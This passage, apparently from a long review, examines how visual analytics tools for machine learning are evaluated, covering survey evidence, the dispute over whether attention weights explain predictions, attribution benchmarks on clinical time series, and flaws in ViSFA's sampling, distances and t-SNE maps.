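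Most of the experts were machine-learning specialists, which matters when a tool also requires knowledge of another field. One paper's hypothetical domain expert was "not conversant with complex modeling techniques" but had to interpret a model's weights and residuals (the gaps between predicted and actual values). Few papers reported how much training users needed or where they got confused.

The data were also familiar. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven CIFAR-10 and six MNIST, all image collections that machine-learning researchers have studied for years. Designers often showed that a new tool revealed a pattern others had already found. This is a sound first check. If LSTMVis had failed to find nesting depth in its artificial language of parentheses, nobody should have trusted it with newspaper text. But a team that already knows the pattern can keep adjusting its tool until the pattern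 appears, which a user with new data can't do. One team in the audit admitted that handwritten digits were so simple that testing on them taught it little about diagnosing or refining a model.

Subramonyam and Hullman also wanted to know how hard it had been to find the published examples. An insight found in an afternoon suggests a more dependable tool than one that took three months to find, but readers usually can't tell how long the search took. LSTMVis was an exception, because its designers said they had explored many possible analyses before choosing the ones in the paper.

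Their proposed remedy is mostly better reporting. Authors would state how long the examples took to find, how long users needed to learn the tool, what confused them and when they failed, and how the model performed before and after any change. This would take far less work than an experiment, and it would let readers discount a striking example that took months to find.

### Design studies and controlled comparisons

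Case studies still have value. As *Model Literacy* (2026) points out, different claims about a tool need different kinds of evidence, and much of the research in the 2023 audit is closer to what visualisation researchers call a design study. In a design study, a team works with domain experts on one real problem, builds a tool for it, checks that the tool helps with that problem and reports lessons for other designers.

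AttributionHeatmap, ViSFA's predecessor, can be read this way. Its charts led a company's engineers to collect better data, which made the model more accurate. The company benefited even if nobody else ever uses the tool, and other designers can learn from the team's approach. Subramonyam and Hullman object only when authors conclude that such displays, or human knowledge in general, improve machine learning. They often found such conclusions, and later papers cited the earlier ones as proof that visual analytics had "achieved great success".

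A general claim needs a controlled comparison. To find out whether class-level charts help analysts improve the intensive-care mortality model, researchers could recruit 60 analysts who had no part in designing the charts. They would randomly assign half to use the charts and half to use the usual accuracy figures and plots. Everyone would start with the same model and have the same data and amount of time. The researchers would then test all 60 revised models, including any that had got worse, on patients no analyst had seen. With random assignment, a clear difference between the two groups' averages would be hard to explain by anything but the charts. DeepSeer's 28-person comparison with LIME was a smaller study along these lines.

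Few teams run such experiments. Of 230 papers on visual analytics systems from three conferences between 2007 and 2021, about 48% used case studies and 32% used interviews, while fewer than 7% ran experiments (Zhang, 2026, *Complex Cognition*). Everyday use rarely provides the missing evidence, since many tools built for a particular application are never used in the real world, according to *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024).

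Zhang considers experiments the only reliable way to show that a system improves analysis, but he has some sympathy with researchers who avoid them, because the work is open-ended. When asked to compare several models, one analyst will go through them one at a time and another will go feature by feature. Letting participants choose their own method makes the results harder to interpret, but imposing one forces some of them to work in a way they find unnatural, and they may fail for that reason. As a compromise, he proposes testing the core parts of a system separately, as one team did with two subtasks of a tool for labelling sports videos.

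Even if each part of a tool works well, though, the whole may not. In *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos, Hullman and colleagues (2020) describe an "attribution problem". If an analyst ends up with a better model, the improvement might come from the algorithm, her expertise or the rounds of adjustment between the two. They suggest comparing people working with AI against AI alone and people alone. In the mortality experiment, this would mean adding a group of models tuned automatically, without anyone looking at charts. They also warn that separating the components can disrupt what researchers want to measure, because discoveries often come from the back-and-forth between analyst and model.

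### People can act on what they see

Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) give the most confident reply to the sceptics in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. They collected 184 papers presented between 2016 and 2025 at IEEE VIS, the main conference on visualisation, and recorded what users did with each tool. In 60.3% of the papers, users took an action through the tool, such as correcting a label or changing a setting. In a further 12.5%, they acted outside it, for example by rewriting code. Another 12% only described actions users might take, and 15.2% reported none.

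Among the 118 workflows for developing models, the most common action was adjusting hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the size of each update to the weights. Users did this in 39 workflows, changed the input features in 28, selected different samples in 25 and edited the data in 20. Xing and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers in which users act through the tool has grown, to about 65% since 2022. They conclude that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning.

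The survey looks like a reliable record of what the papers report. Six people coded the papers, and on 41 papers that two of them coded independently, they agreed 94% of the time. The survey shows that people do more with these tools than look at them.

The 60.3% figure does not show that these actions were beneficial. None of the coding scheme's 24 categories records whether the model improved, by how much, or compared with what. An analyst who made a model worse by deleting the wrong patients would count towards the figure just like one who fixed it, and so would Jane's changes to the RetainVis model. The scheme also does not separate experts' actions from authors' demonstrations. Subramonyam and Hullman did separate them, which reduced 27 papers in their sample to 15.

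The papers are also a selected sample. A team whose tool produced nothing useful has little to submit to a conference, and if it does submit a paper, it is unlikely to choose its failures as examples. The 60.3% is therefore the share of published papers in which somebody acted. Even if it rose to 100%, we couldn't use it to work out how often a new user would benefit.

A visual tool can fairly be compared with what the same people could do without it, using a spreadsheet and some standard plots. When reviewers of *iGAiVA* (2024), a tool for improving text classifiers, asked why a program could not do the analyst's part, its designers reasonably replied that the benchmark should be the real situation, in which no automated solution exists, rather than a speculative one in which it does. For tuning hyperparameters, the most common action in the 2026 survey, automatic methods already exist,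 so comparing visual tools with them is also fair.

### A theory of why knowledge should help

Besides counting, Xing and colleagues offer a theory of why analysts should be useful, which treats building a model as a search. At first the candidates are all possible programs. Choosing a recurrent network rules out most of them, and fixing its size rules out many more. Training then follows a path through those that remain, and an analyst changes that path whenever she edits the data or adjusts a setting. If she has knowledge that the algorithm lacks, the search may need to try far fewer candidates.

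The mathematics comes from Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, and Chen is also an author of the 2026 survey. In simplified form, the value of a step in an analysis is

value = (uncertainty removed − potential distortion) / cost

Uncertainty, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of N when N candidates are equally likely, so halving the candidates removes one bit. The cost may be time, money or effort. The distortion term accounts for anything important that the step may have thrown away.

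Suppose a model has five settings with ten possible values each, which gives 100,000 combinations. At ten minutes per training run, trying them all would take nearly two years. An analyst looks at charts of some early runs, decides that three of the settings hardly matter, and fixes them. That leaves 100 combinations, which take about 17 hours to try. She has removed about ten bits of uncertainty with perhaps an hour's work.

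In this theory, charts fall between accuracy scores and raw data. An accuracy score is quick to read but leaves out nearly everything that might suggest what to change, while the raw data would take far too long to read. Xing and colleagues argue that statistics and charts together offer a better trade-off than statistics alone. *An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification*, by Tam, Kothari and Chen, had already applied the theory in two case studies, modelling the "soft knowledge" that analysts can add while building decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions.

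This explains well how a tool could help, but the same formula shows how it could do harm. If one of the three settings did matter, the analyst has spent 17 hours searching the wrong settings. The value of her knowledge depends on the distortion term, a risk that Xing and colleagues mention but don't estimate for the papers in their survey. They say that the survey confirmed the advantages of visual analytics, but analysts who trusted misleading charts would have changed just as many settings, so the counts would be the same whether or not the theory was right.

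Researchers could test the theory by giving some analysts both charts and statistics, giving others only the statistics, and counting the training runs they need to reach a given accuracy. If charts add value, the analysts who have them should need fewer runs. This is the controlled comparison that sceptics have been asking for.

### When no one changes the model

Both surveys focus mostly on changes to models, which suits tools for developers. A doctor on a ward doesn't retrain the mortality model, so a tool is useful to her if it helps her decide when to rely on a prediction. Xing and colleagues found 28 papers whose tools only explain. They treat these as incomplete and recommend that every explanation suggest an action, but they also ask whether understanding without action might sometimes be the right aim, for instance when a regulator audits a model.

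They also ask how anyone could tell whether such a tool improves a model when the action happens elsewhere, hours or days later. This is just as hard to answer when the outcome is a patient's treatment. Researchers would have to follow the doctor's decisions after she closes the tool and compare them with those of doctors who had the same predictions but no explanation.

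## Do the displayed scores show what the model uses?

A doctor who relies on an explanation needs its scores to describe the model, and a clear chart doesn't guarantee that they do. Suppose the network behind ViSFA predicts that a student will fail because of what she did on day 40. Its highest attention weight may still fall on day 43, whose hidden state contains some information from day 40. ViSFA's attention filter could then hide day 40 and keep day 43. The chart would look as clear as a correct one, so finding the mistake would require testing the scores against the network.

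### The dispute over attention

If attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained LSTMs that read each text in both directions, on tasks ranging from film reviews to question answering. Two tasks used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, which average about 2,000 words. One was to identify patients with a diabetes code, and the other was to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

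For each word, Jain and Wallace computed the gradient and recorded how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. They compared both results with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two measures put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if the measures agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged 0.38 to 0.47 on the hospital tasks, or agreement on roughly 70% of pairs, but only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. Gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

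When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word by itself, τ rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. They suspect that the LSTM's hidden states lower τ because each one includes information from other words.

Next, they kept the trained network and its hidden states and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held a large share. An algorithm that searched for weights as different as possible from the originals often found some that kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times. Diabetes was a partial exception, because new weights did change the prediction when the network had originally predicted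 diabetes. This may be because a few words in the summary are enough to identify the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but not the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights separately for each text rather than training a network to produce them. Because an average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, many different weightings will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the original one false.

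In one of the tests they proposed, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the networks with equal attention weights on every word and compared F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. An attention heatmap can explain little about a network that does equally well when every word has equal weight.

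They also passed the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes data, this network scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while using different attention weights. One diabetes network matched the original's F1 of 0.775, even though its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. When the simpler network used weights from a more extreme version, it scored only 0.503 on diabetes, but on anaemia it did as well as with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to give the one true explanation of a prediction.

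Both papers matter for tools that filter events by attention. The reply did not overturn the finding that attention agrees only weakly with gradients, so a slider based on gradients would probably keep different events from a slider based on attention. But the events that an attention slider keeps aren't arbitrary, and many of them probably help predict the outcome. ViSFA's charts may therefore be a fair guide to the days that distinguish passing from failing students, but a poorer guide to the days the network relied on. Designers could retrain their network with equal attention weights and remove the slider if accuracy didn't drop.

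More recent results are just as mixed. *CVTA* (2026) presents a model for irregularly timed measurements and tests its attention by setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest. Prediction error rose substantially and consistently. The paper cites this as evidence that the weights are faithful, but the test shows only that the top three variables matter as a group, not that a chart of the weights would show each variable's importance correctly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models under instructions not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the words "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed, so a chart of those weights would look the same in both cases.

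### A sum is not an effect

RetainEX's contribution scores add up exactly to the model's total, but a user can still misread them. For example, if a patient has two visits with values of 2 and 1 and attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the contributions are 1.6 and 0.2, and the output is 1.8. If one visit is removed and the other's value is held fixed, the remaining visit has a weight of 1, because attention weights must add up to 1.

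| Visit | Attention | Value | Contribution score | Output without the visit | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Removing the first visit lowers the output by 0.8, half of its contribution score. Removing the second raises the output, even though its score was positive. For a visit with attention a and value v, in a record with output s, the drop is

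drop = a (v − s) / (1 − a)

Because s is a weighted average of the values, a visit pushes the output up only if its value is above that average. The contribution scores describe correctly how the model arrived at 1.8. But removing a visit with a bar of 1.6 would not lower the total by 1.6, though a doctor who sees the bar will probably assume it would. RetainEX would recompute its attention weights without the visit, so the drop could differ again.

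Removing one item at a time can also mislead. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two items shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both reduces the output to 0. Two visits with the same diagnosis in a hospital record could each look irrelevant for this reason.

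Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and prove that it also makes the gradients of important attention scores nearly zero. They compare it to a firing squad of two, where stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner. Their method, GIM, flattens the attention weights when computing gradients, which approximates the effect of removing several items together.

### Planting the answer in the data

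Nobody knows for certain which readings a network used to predict a real patient's death, so researchers build artificial data in which they know where the signal is. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 datasets of random series, each with 50 features over 50 time steps. They added a constant to certain features at certain times for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks (which slide small filters along a sequence), and reported results for those with accuracy above 95%. They used ten attribution methods to score every feature at every step.

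The attribution methods usually found the right time steps but not the right features. If one feature mattered at step 20, nearly all 50 features at that step got high scores. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring features lowered accuracy about as much as masking features at random. A chart from such a method could point a doctor to the right hour of an intensive-care stay but the wrong measurement, a problem that matters most for tools that rank features.

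Ismail and colleagues improved the attribution scores by handling time and features separately. Their method masks each time step in turn and measures how much all the attribution scores change. At the steps where they change most, it masks each feature in turn, measures the change again, and multiplies the two results. For a convolutional network on one dataset, this raised the score for finding the planted signal from 0.225 to 0.335, where 1 is perfect. That result is still poor, and the extra masking makes the method much slower.

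### Which methods do well now

Integrated Gradients has the steadiest record in recent benchmarks. It moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline, often all zeros, to the patient's actual values, and computes

score = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient along the way

The scores add up to the difference between the prediction for the patient and the prediction for the baseline.

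In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They trained a transformer and two recurrent networks, one with an added attention layer, to predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes. For about 1,000 patients per task, they removed the features that each explanation method ranked as relevant, which should lower the predicted probability a lot, and then those it ranked as irrelevant, which should hardly change it. A combined score was higher for methods that did well on both tests.

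Integrated Gradients beat random scores in all nine combinations of model and task. Two popular methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, each did worse than random scores in three of the nine. GIM did worse in two, although its designers had reported good results on language models.

The best method was gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. For the two-visit patient this gives 1.6 and 0.2, the same as the contribution scores, because the gradient for each weight is the value it multiplies. Raw attention ignores those values, so a visit with a large weight could contribute nothing. Gradient-weighted attention only works on networks with attention, so it could be tested on only six combinations, and it beat Integrated Gradients in four. Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention, so their result does not justify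 ViSFA's slider.

Speed also matters for class-level summaries, which need scores for every patient. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which was faster than LIME.

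Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, did include raw attention. Their models use a person's history of short videos or film ratings to predict what they will watch next, or whether they will keep watching. The researchers sorted each history by attribution score, blanked out 5% of the events at a time, and correlated each group's average score with the predicted probability that remained. A faithful method should give a correlation close to −1, because blanking the most important events should leave the lowest probability.

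For a plain transformer, raw attention scored −0.951 on film ratings but +0.930 on videos, where its ranking was almost exactly backwards. Weighting attention by gradients changed these scores to −0.986 and −0.825. When the video histories were lengthened from 100 to 1,000 videos, the gradient-weighted score weakened to −0.308 for the plain transformer but stayed below −0.92 for two other transformers. Pandey and colleagues attribute the weaker result to attention's tendency to spread almost evenly over long sequences.

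Integrated Gradients scored between −0.91 and −0.97 throughout. But Pandey and colleagues applied it only to convolutional networks and the attention methods only to transformers, so we can't tell from these scores which method would better explain the same model.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) compared six methods on the MIMIC-III mortality task under two measures. The older measure removes the highest-scoring 10% of readings all at once and counts how many predictions stay the same. The new one, cumulative prediction difference, removes 50 readings in order of importance and adds up the size of every change in the prediction.

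| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | Cumulative difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, without signs | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

An invented example shows why the order of the methods changes. Reading A raises the risk by 0.20, B lowers it by 0.18, and C and D raise it by 0.03 each. One method correctly ranks A and B highest, and another wrongly picks C and D. If the test removes each method's two readings together, the risk changes by only 0.02 for the correct method and by 0.06 for the wrong one, so the wrong method looks better. Adding the sizes of the separate changes instead gives 0.38 for A and B and 0.06 for C and D.

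Jang and colleagues designed both the new measure and the method that scores best on it, a variant of Integrated Gradients that leaves stretches of the series intact. Ordinary Integrated Gradients, which they did not design, came second. It looks like the safest default for a new tool, with gradient-weighted attention as a faster option for networks that have attention. However, all three benchmarks test methods by removing parts of the input, so they share the weaknesses of that approach.

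### Tests to show beside the chart

A tool could let users run a deletion test themselves. Next to a patient's chart, it might show that blanking the ten highest-scoring readings lowers the predicted risk by 0.20, while blanking ten random readings lowers it by 0.02. The test is easy to understand and takes little computation. Its main weakness is that it can produce unrealistic inputs. A blood pressure of zero, for example, is impossible in a living patient, and a network trained without such records may react to the unrealistic value rather than to the missing information. Replacing the reading with an average value helps, but the average may still not fit the readings from the surrounding hours. Deletion also underestimates the importance of readings that duplicate one another, as the example of self-repair shows.

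To deal with unfamiliar inputs, Pandey and colleagues trained a second model with 5% of events missing at random, then deleted events from that model's inputs. *AnchorMoE* (2026) retrains a model on only the 20% of time steps that a method ranks highest and measures its accuracy. Both approaches test a different model from the original, and that model may rely on different events. Retraining shows that the chosen steps contain useful information, but the original model may have ignored it.

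Planted signals avoid some of these problems. *AnchorMoE* hides short wave shapes in noise, together with decoys, and checks whether attribution methods find the shapes. A hospital could similarly add an artificial pattern to a copy of its records, train a network on the copy, and check whether the charts show the pattern. If they don't, the network may be using something else. In one experiment in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025), a transformer linked a class to a pattern that was meant to be irrelevant, so an accurate explanation of that network would have failed this kind of test.

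The same problem arises when medical knowledge defines the correct explanation. *TimeSAE* (2026) uses heart traces in which the expected answer is the sharp spike of each beat, the QRS interval. If a network predicts from another part of the trace, an explanation method that accurately shows this will score badly.

Tests based on deletion and tests based on planted signals can also give conflicting results. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used both to evaluate three attribution methods on artificial series of 150 steps. The planted signal was twice as strong or twice as long in one class as in the other. The two tests often contradicted each other on which class had the better explanations, and their results correlated only weakly.

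In the planted-signal test, the methods located the signal better in the class where it was stronger or longer in seven of eight datasets. This is a problem for class-level summaries because, if attribution works better for patients who died than for survivors, a difference between their charts may partly reflect that difference in accuracy. Deletion tests have a similar bias on real data, according to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), so tools should report results for each class separately. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that no flat list of scores can faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole.

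Randomising a network's weights is a quick way to detect useless scores. Ismail and colleagues mention an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who scrambled a network's weights and measured how much its attributions changed. If a chart hardly changes after the network has lost everything it learned, the chart can't be describing what the network learned. But a method can pass this test and still be wrong. Raw attention would normally change along with the weights that produce it, yet Pandey and colleagues found that it ranked events backwards.

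A tool could also train the same network several times from different random starting points and show each score as a range. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this with eight networks. Attention was surprisingly stable on single sentences from film reviews, but varied widely for patients without diabetes. When the range is wide, users should not base a theory on a single score. The scores may still be right, because networks can reach the same prediction from different evidence, and each explanation may be accurate for its own network. A narrow range can also mislead, because an attribution method that always favours the most recent hours will produce similar charts for all eight networks, whatever evidence they use.

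## Do sampling, clustering and projection keep comparisons fair?

A chart of contribution scores can compare classes unfairly even when the scores describe the network correctly. ViSFA samples, cleans, groups and summarises thousands of sequences before it compares two classes, and each step can distort one class more than the other.

The most obvious problem is unequal class sizes. In ViSFA's hospital data, about ten patients survived for every one who died, so a chart of totals would mostly show that ratio. Percentages and medians avoid this, but their margins of error are about three times as wide for the patients who died, because there are only a tenth as many of them.

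ViSFA's equal samples make the charts comparable but can lead readers to overestimate how often patients with a given pattern die. Suppose a pattern occurs in half of the patients who died and a tenth of those who survived. In samples of 1,000 deaths and 1,000 survivors, 500 patients who died and 100 who survived have the pattern, so 83% of the patients with the pattern died. If the hospital actually has ten survivors for every death, 1,000 deaths would correspond to 10,000 survivors, 1,000 of them with the pattern, and the true figure would be 33%. A tool that balances its classes should therefore show the real proportions next to the chart.

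### Side by side, overlaid or subtracted

A teacher who wants to compare forum use by passing and failing students could look at two charts side by side, two lines on the same axes, or a single line showing the difference. In *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison*, Gleicher (2018) calls these designs juxtaposition, superposition and explicit encoding.

Side-by-side charts are familiar and keep each class's data intact, but the teacher has to remember one chart while looking at the other, so she can easily miss small differences. Overlaid lines make small differences visible until there are too many lines to tell apart. A computed difference saves her from comparing the classes by eye but discards the original values. A gap of two clicks could mean 3 against 1 or 102 against 100, and only the first is likely to matter.

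*Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers and found 245 comparative displays. Of these, 106 were side by side, 39 were overlaid, 38 showed computed differences and 55 combined several designs. Only 15 of the papers measured how well people performed with the displays, and no design was consistently best. Overlaying is supposed to suit small differences, but side-by-side charts sometimes worked better for judging the overall shape of the data. Combined designs did well. In a bar-chart study by Srinivasan and colleagues, people liked a difference chart least on its own and most when it was overlaid on the original bars.

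ViSFA puts its classes side by side, and pointing at a day in one chart shows that day's values in all of them, so viewers have less to remember when comparing classes. The bars for group size are more of a problem because they use a logarithmic scale. If the axis starts at 1, the bar for a group of 1,000 students is only three times as long as the bar for a group of 10.

### Comparing classes and comparing models

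Models are easier to compare fairly than classes, because two models can be run on the same cases, while two classes contain different people. *DeepCompare*, a tool from the late 2010s, compares two networks this way. Murugesan, Malik and colleagues tried it on film reviews with an LSTM and a convolutional network, whose accuracies were 76.5% and 76.3%. The whole collection had 10,625 reviews, so the gap amounts to 21 reviews at most. But the convolutional network did better on negative reviews and the LSTM on positive ones, which the overall accuracies don't show.

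With DeepCompare, an analyst can filter for negative reviews that one network classified correctly and the other misclassified, and then read them. Because both networks classified the same reviews, she can compare their results review by review before summarising. ViSFA has to summarise the passing and failing students as groups before comparing them, because no student in one group has a counterpart in the other.

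DeepCompare still lacks a control for random variation. Two copies of the LSTM trained from different random starting points would probably also have disagreed on some reviews, and nobody knows how many. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Signatures of Code*, built this control into CLIC, a tool that compares how language models write programs. They had ten models attempt 22 machine-learning tasks 1,000 times each, then repeated the whole experiment. To compare two sets of programs, CLIC counts the words in each program and trains a decision tree to guess which set the program came from.

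When both sets came from the same model, the tree was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It separated different models very well. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differed so consistently in their use of one option, "exist_ok", that this word alone was almost enough to tell them apart. The user can click on the word to see the programs that contain it.

ViSFA's users could run a similar control by randomly splitting the passing students in half and treating the halves as two classes. If the charts for the halves differ as much as those for passing and failing students, the original difference means little.

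### One hundred students, thirty places

ViSFA's sampling merges the closest sequences into clusters and draws one sequence from each. Suppose a user wants a sample of 30 from a hypothetical class of 100 students, where 71 have nearly identical records, perhaps because they stopped logging in, and the other 29 each have a record unlike anyone else's.

The closest pairs are all among the 71, so the first 70 merges combine those students into one cluster. The other 29 remain clusters of one. ViSFA stops at these 30 clusters and draws one student from each, so the common pattern's share drops from 71% to one in 30, or 3.3%.

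A summary of this sample can badly misrepresent the class. Suppose that one day the 71 students made no clicks and the others made 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 29. The median is 0 for the class but 14.5 for the sample.

Weighting corrects this. If each sampled student counts as many times as there are students in the cluster, the estimated share of the common pattern is

(71 × 1 + 29 × 0) / 100 = 71%

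and the weighted median is 0 again. Two standard alternatives need no weights. Simple random sampling gives every student the same chance. Proportional sampling gives each group places according to its size, which here means treating the 29 unusual students as one group, since each of them alone would be entitled to only 0.3 of a place.

| Method | Students with the common pattern, out of 30 | Estimated share | Chance of including a given unusual student |
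|---|---|---|---|
| One per cluster | 1 | 3.3% | 100% |
| One per cluster, weighted | 1 | 71% | 100% |
| Simple random | usually 17 to 25 | 71% on average | 30% |
| Proportional | 21 | 70% | 31% |

The last column shows a strength of ViSFA's method. A simple random sample would miss a rare type with three members about a third of the time. A hospital looking for unusual reactions to a drug would rather have one patient of every type than twenty-one nearly identical ones. Picking one sequence per cluster is a good way to list the kinds of sequence in a class, but without weights it can't show how common each kind is.

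Wang and colleagues write that their method "guarantees enhanced precision and population depiction" compared with other sampling methods. Stratified sampling can achieve this if the estimate weights each group by its size, but they describe no weights. Even with weights, a single student would represent all 71, which is a problem unless the 71 are nearly identical. They may not be, because ViSFA merges clusters through their nearest members, so a large cluster can be a long chain whose ends have little in common. One student drawn from such a cluster can't show the variation inside it. Drawing several students from each large cluster would help.

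The distortion may also differ between classes. For the hospital model, Wang and colleagues balanced the data by oversampling, which usually means repeating records from the smaller class, and then sampled 10%. Roughly 1,270 of the 14,000 patients had died. If about ten copies of each of their records went into the sampling step, the copies would merge first, because the distance between them is zero, and merging would stop at about one cluster per patient who died. The sample would then include nearly every patient who died, each counted once, but its survivors would be skewed towards unusual cases, making survivors look more varied than they were.

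### Distances between incomplete sequences

Stopping the merging early saves little time, because ViSFA still has to compare every pair of sequences. Its published algorithm compares each pair twice, so 10,000 students with 180 days each require a table of 100 million entries and about 18 billion subtractions. Skipping 3,000 merges saves perhaps 90 million steps, less than 1% of the total. Memory is also a problem, because at eight bytes per entry the table takes up 0.8 gigabytes, and for 100,000 sequences it would take up 80 gigabytes.

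What goes into the table is more worrying. ViSFA adds up the squared differences over the days on which both students have a value, takes the square root and divides by T. If T is the full length of the sequence, students with few days in common will look alike. Here are three invented pairs in a course of 100 days:

| Days in common | Difference on each of those days | Distance, dividing by all 100 days | Distance, dividing by days in common |
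|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 clicks | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 10 clicks | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0 | none to measure | 0 | undefined |

Dividing by 100 makes the second pair closer than the first, although the second pair differs by more than three times as much on every day the two students have in common. Two students with no days in common get a distance of zero, as if their records were identical, so one such student could link two unrelated groups.

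Wang and colleagues' wording is ambiguous. They define T as the length of a sequence, which supports dividing by all 100 days, but they also say that the denominator "penalizes non-null dimensions", which suggests that it counts only the days with values. This matters because ViSFA's attention filter can blank out most of a student's days. If a user kept the top 10% of each student's 180 days, and those days were random, two students would share fewer than two days on average. A safer formula would divide by the number of shared days before taking the square root, which gives 3 and 10 for the first two pairs, and would exclude pairs of students who share too few days.

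### What outlier removal and bands hide

ViSFA's sampling step makes sure that rare sequences are included, but its outlier removal works against this. ViSFA could sample a patient with an unusual complication because their sequence is rare, then remove that patient as an outlier.

Removing the sequences that differ most makes any band narrower and smoother. Wang and colleagues found that the patterns left in the student data were smoother and easier to read, but removal would have this effect whether the removed sequences were noise or the most interesting cases in the class. ViSFA also sets the cut-off separately for each class. If it removed 2% of the passing students and 15% of the failing ones, the failing students would look more uniform than they were. The tool should show how many sequences each class has lost and let the user look at the removed sequences.

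The bands themselves lose information about individuals, because ViSFA calculates the quantiles separately for each day. Suppose two classes have these clicks per day:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, half the students | 2 | 8 |
| Class A, the other half | 8 | 2 |
| Class B, half the students | 2 | 2 |
| Class B, the other half | 8 | 8 |

In both classes and both months, half the values are 2 and half are 8, so the bands are identical. But in class A half the students are losing interest and half are catching up, while in class B nobody changes. A teacher would want to treat these classes differently. ViSFA should group the rising and falling students separately before it draws anything, but in its designers' experiments the grouping step usually found only one group.

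*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in GROVE, a tool for comparing many answers from a language model. GROVE merges the answers into one graph in which shared words become shared points. Some routes through the graph start with the words of one answer and end with those of another, so they match no answer the model wrote. GROVE therefore draws each real answer as one continuous line. ViSFA could similarly draw lines for a dozen real students over each band.

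In three studies by Reif and colleagues, online participants used both the summary graph and a plain list of the same answers. They were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of answers was more varied. With the list, they were 10 points more accurate at finding specific differences between two sets, such as which one mentioned a certain name more often, and about 6 points more accurate on questions about a single set. Most liked the idea of having both.

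### False clusters on the map

ViSFA projects the sequences with t-SNE. Its designers warn in their paper that such maps can be misleading, and recent work has shown the extent of the problem.

t-SNE first converts distances into neighbour shares. If the distance between points i and j is dᵢⱼ, the share that i gives to j is

pᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i extends. The method then moves dots around a flat map until the shares on the map, which it calculates with a slightly different formula, match these as closely as possible.

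Suppose a student has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, and 2σ² is 1. The shares are 0.95 and 0.05. If we add 100 to both squared distances, every term in the formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out, so the shares stay the same and t-SNE draws the same map. But the actual distances have changed from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so the neighbour that was twice as far away as the other is now almost equally far.

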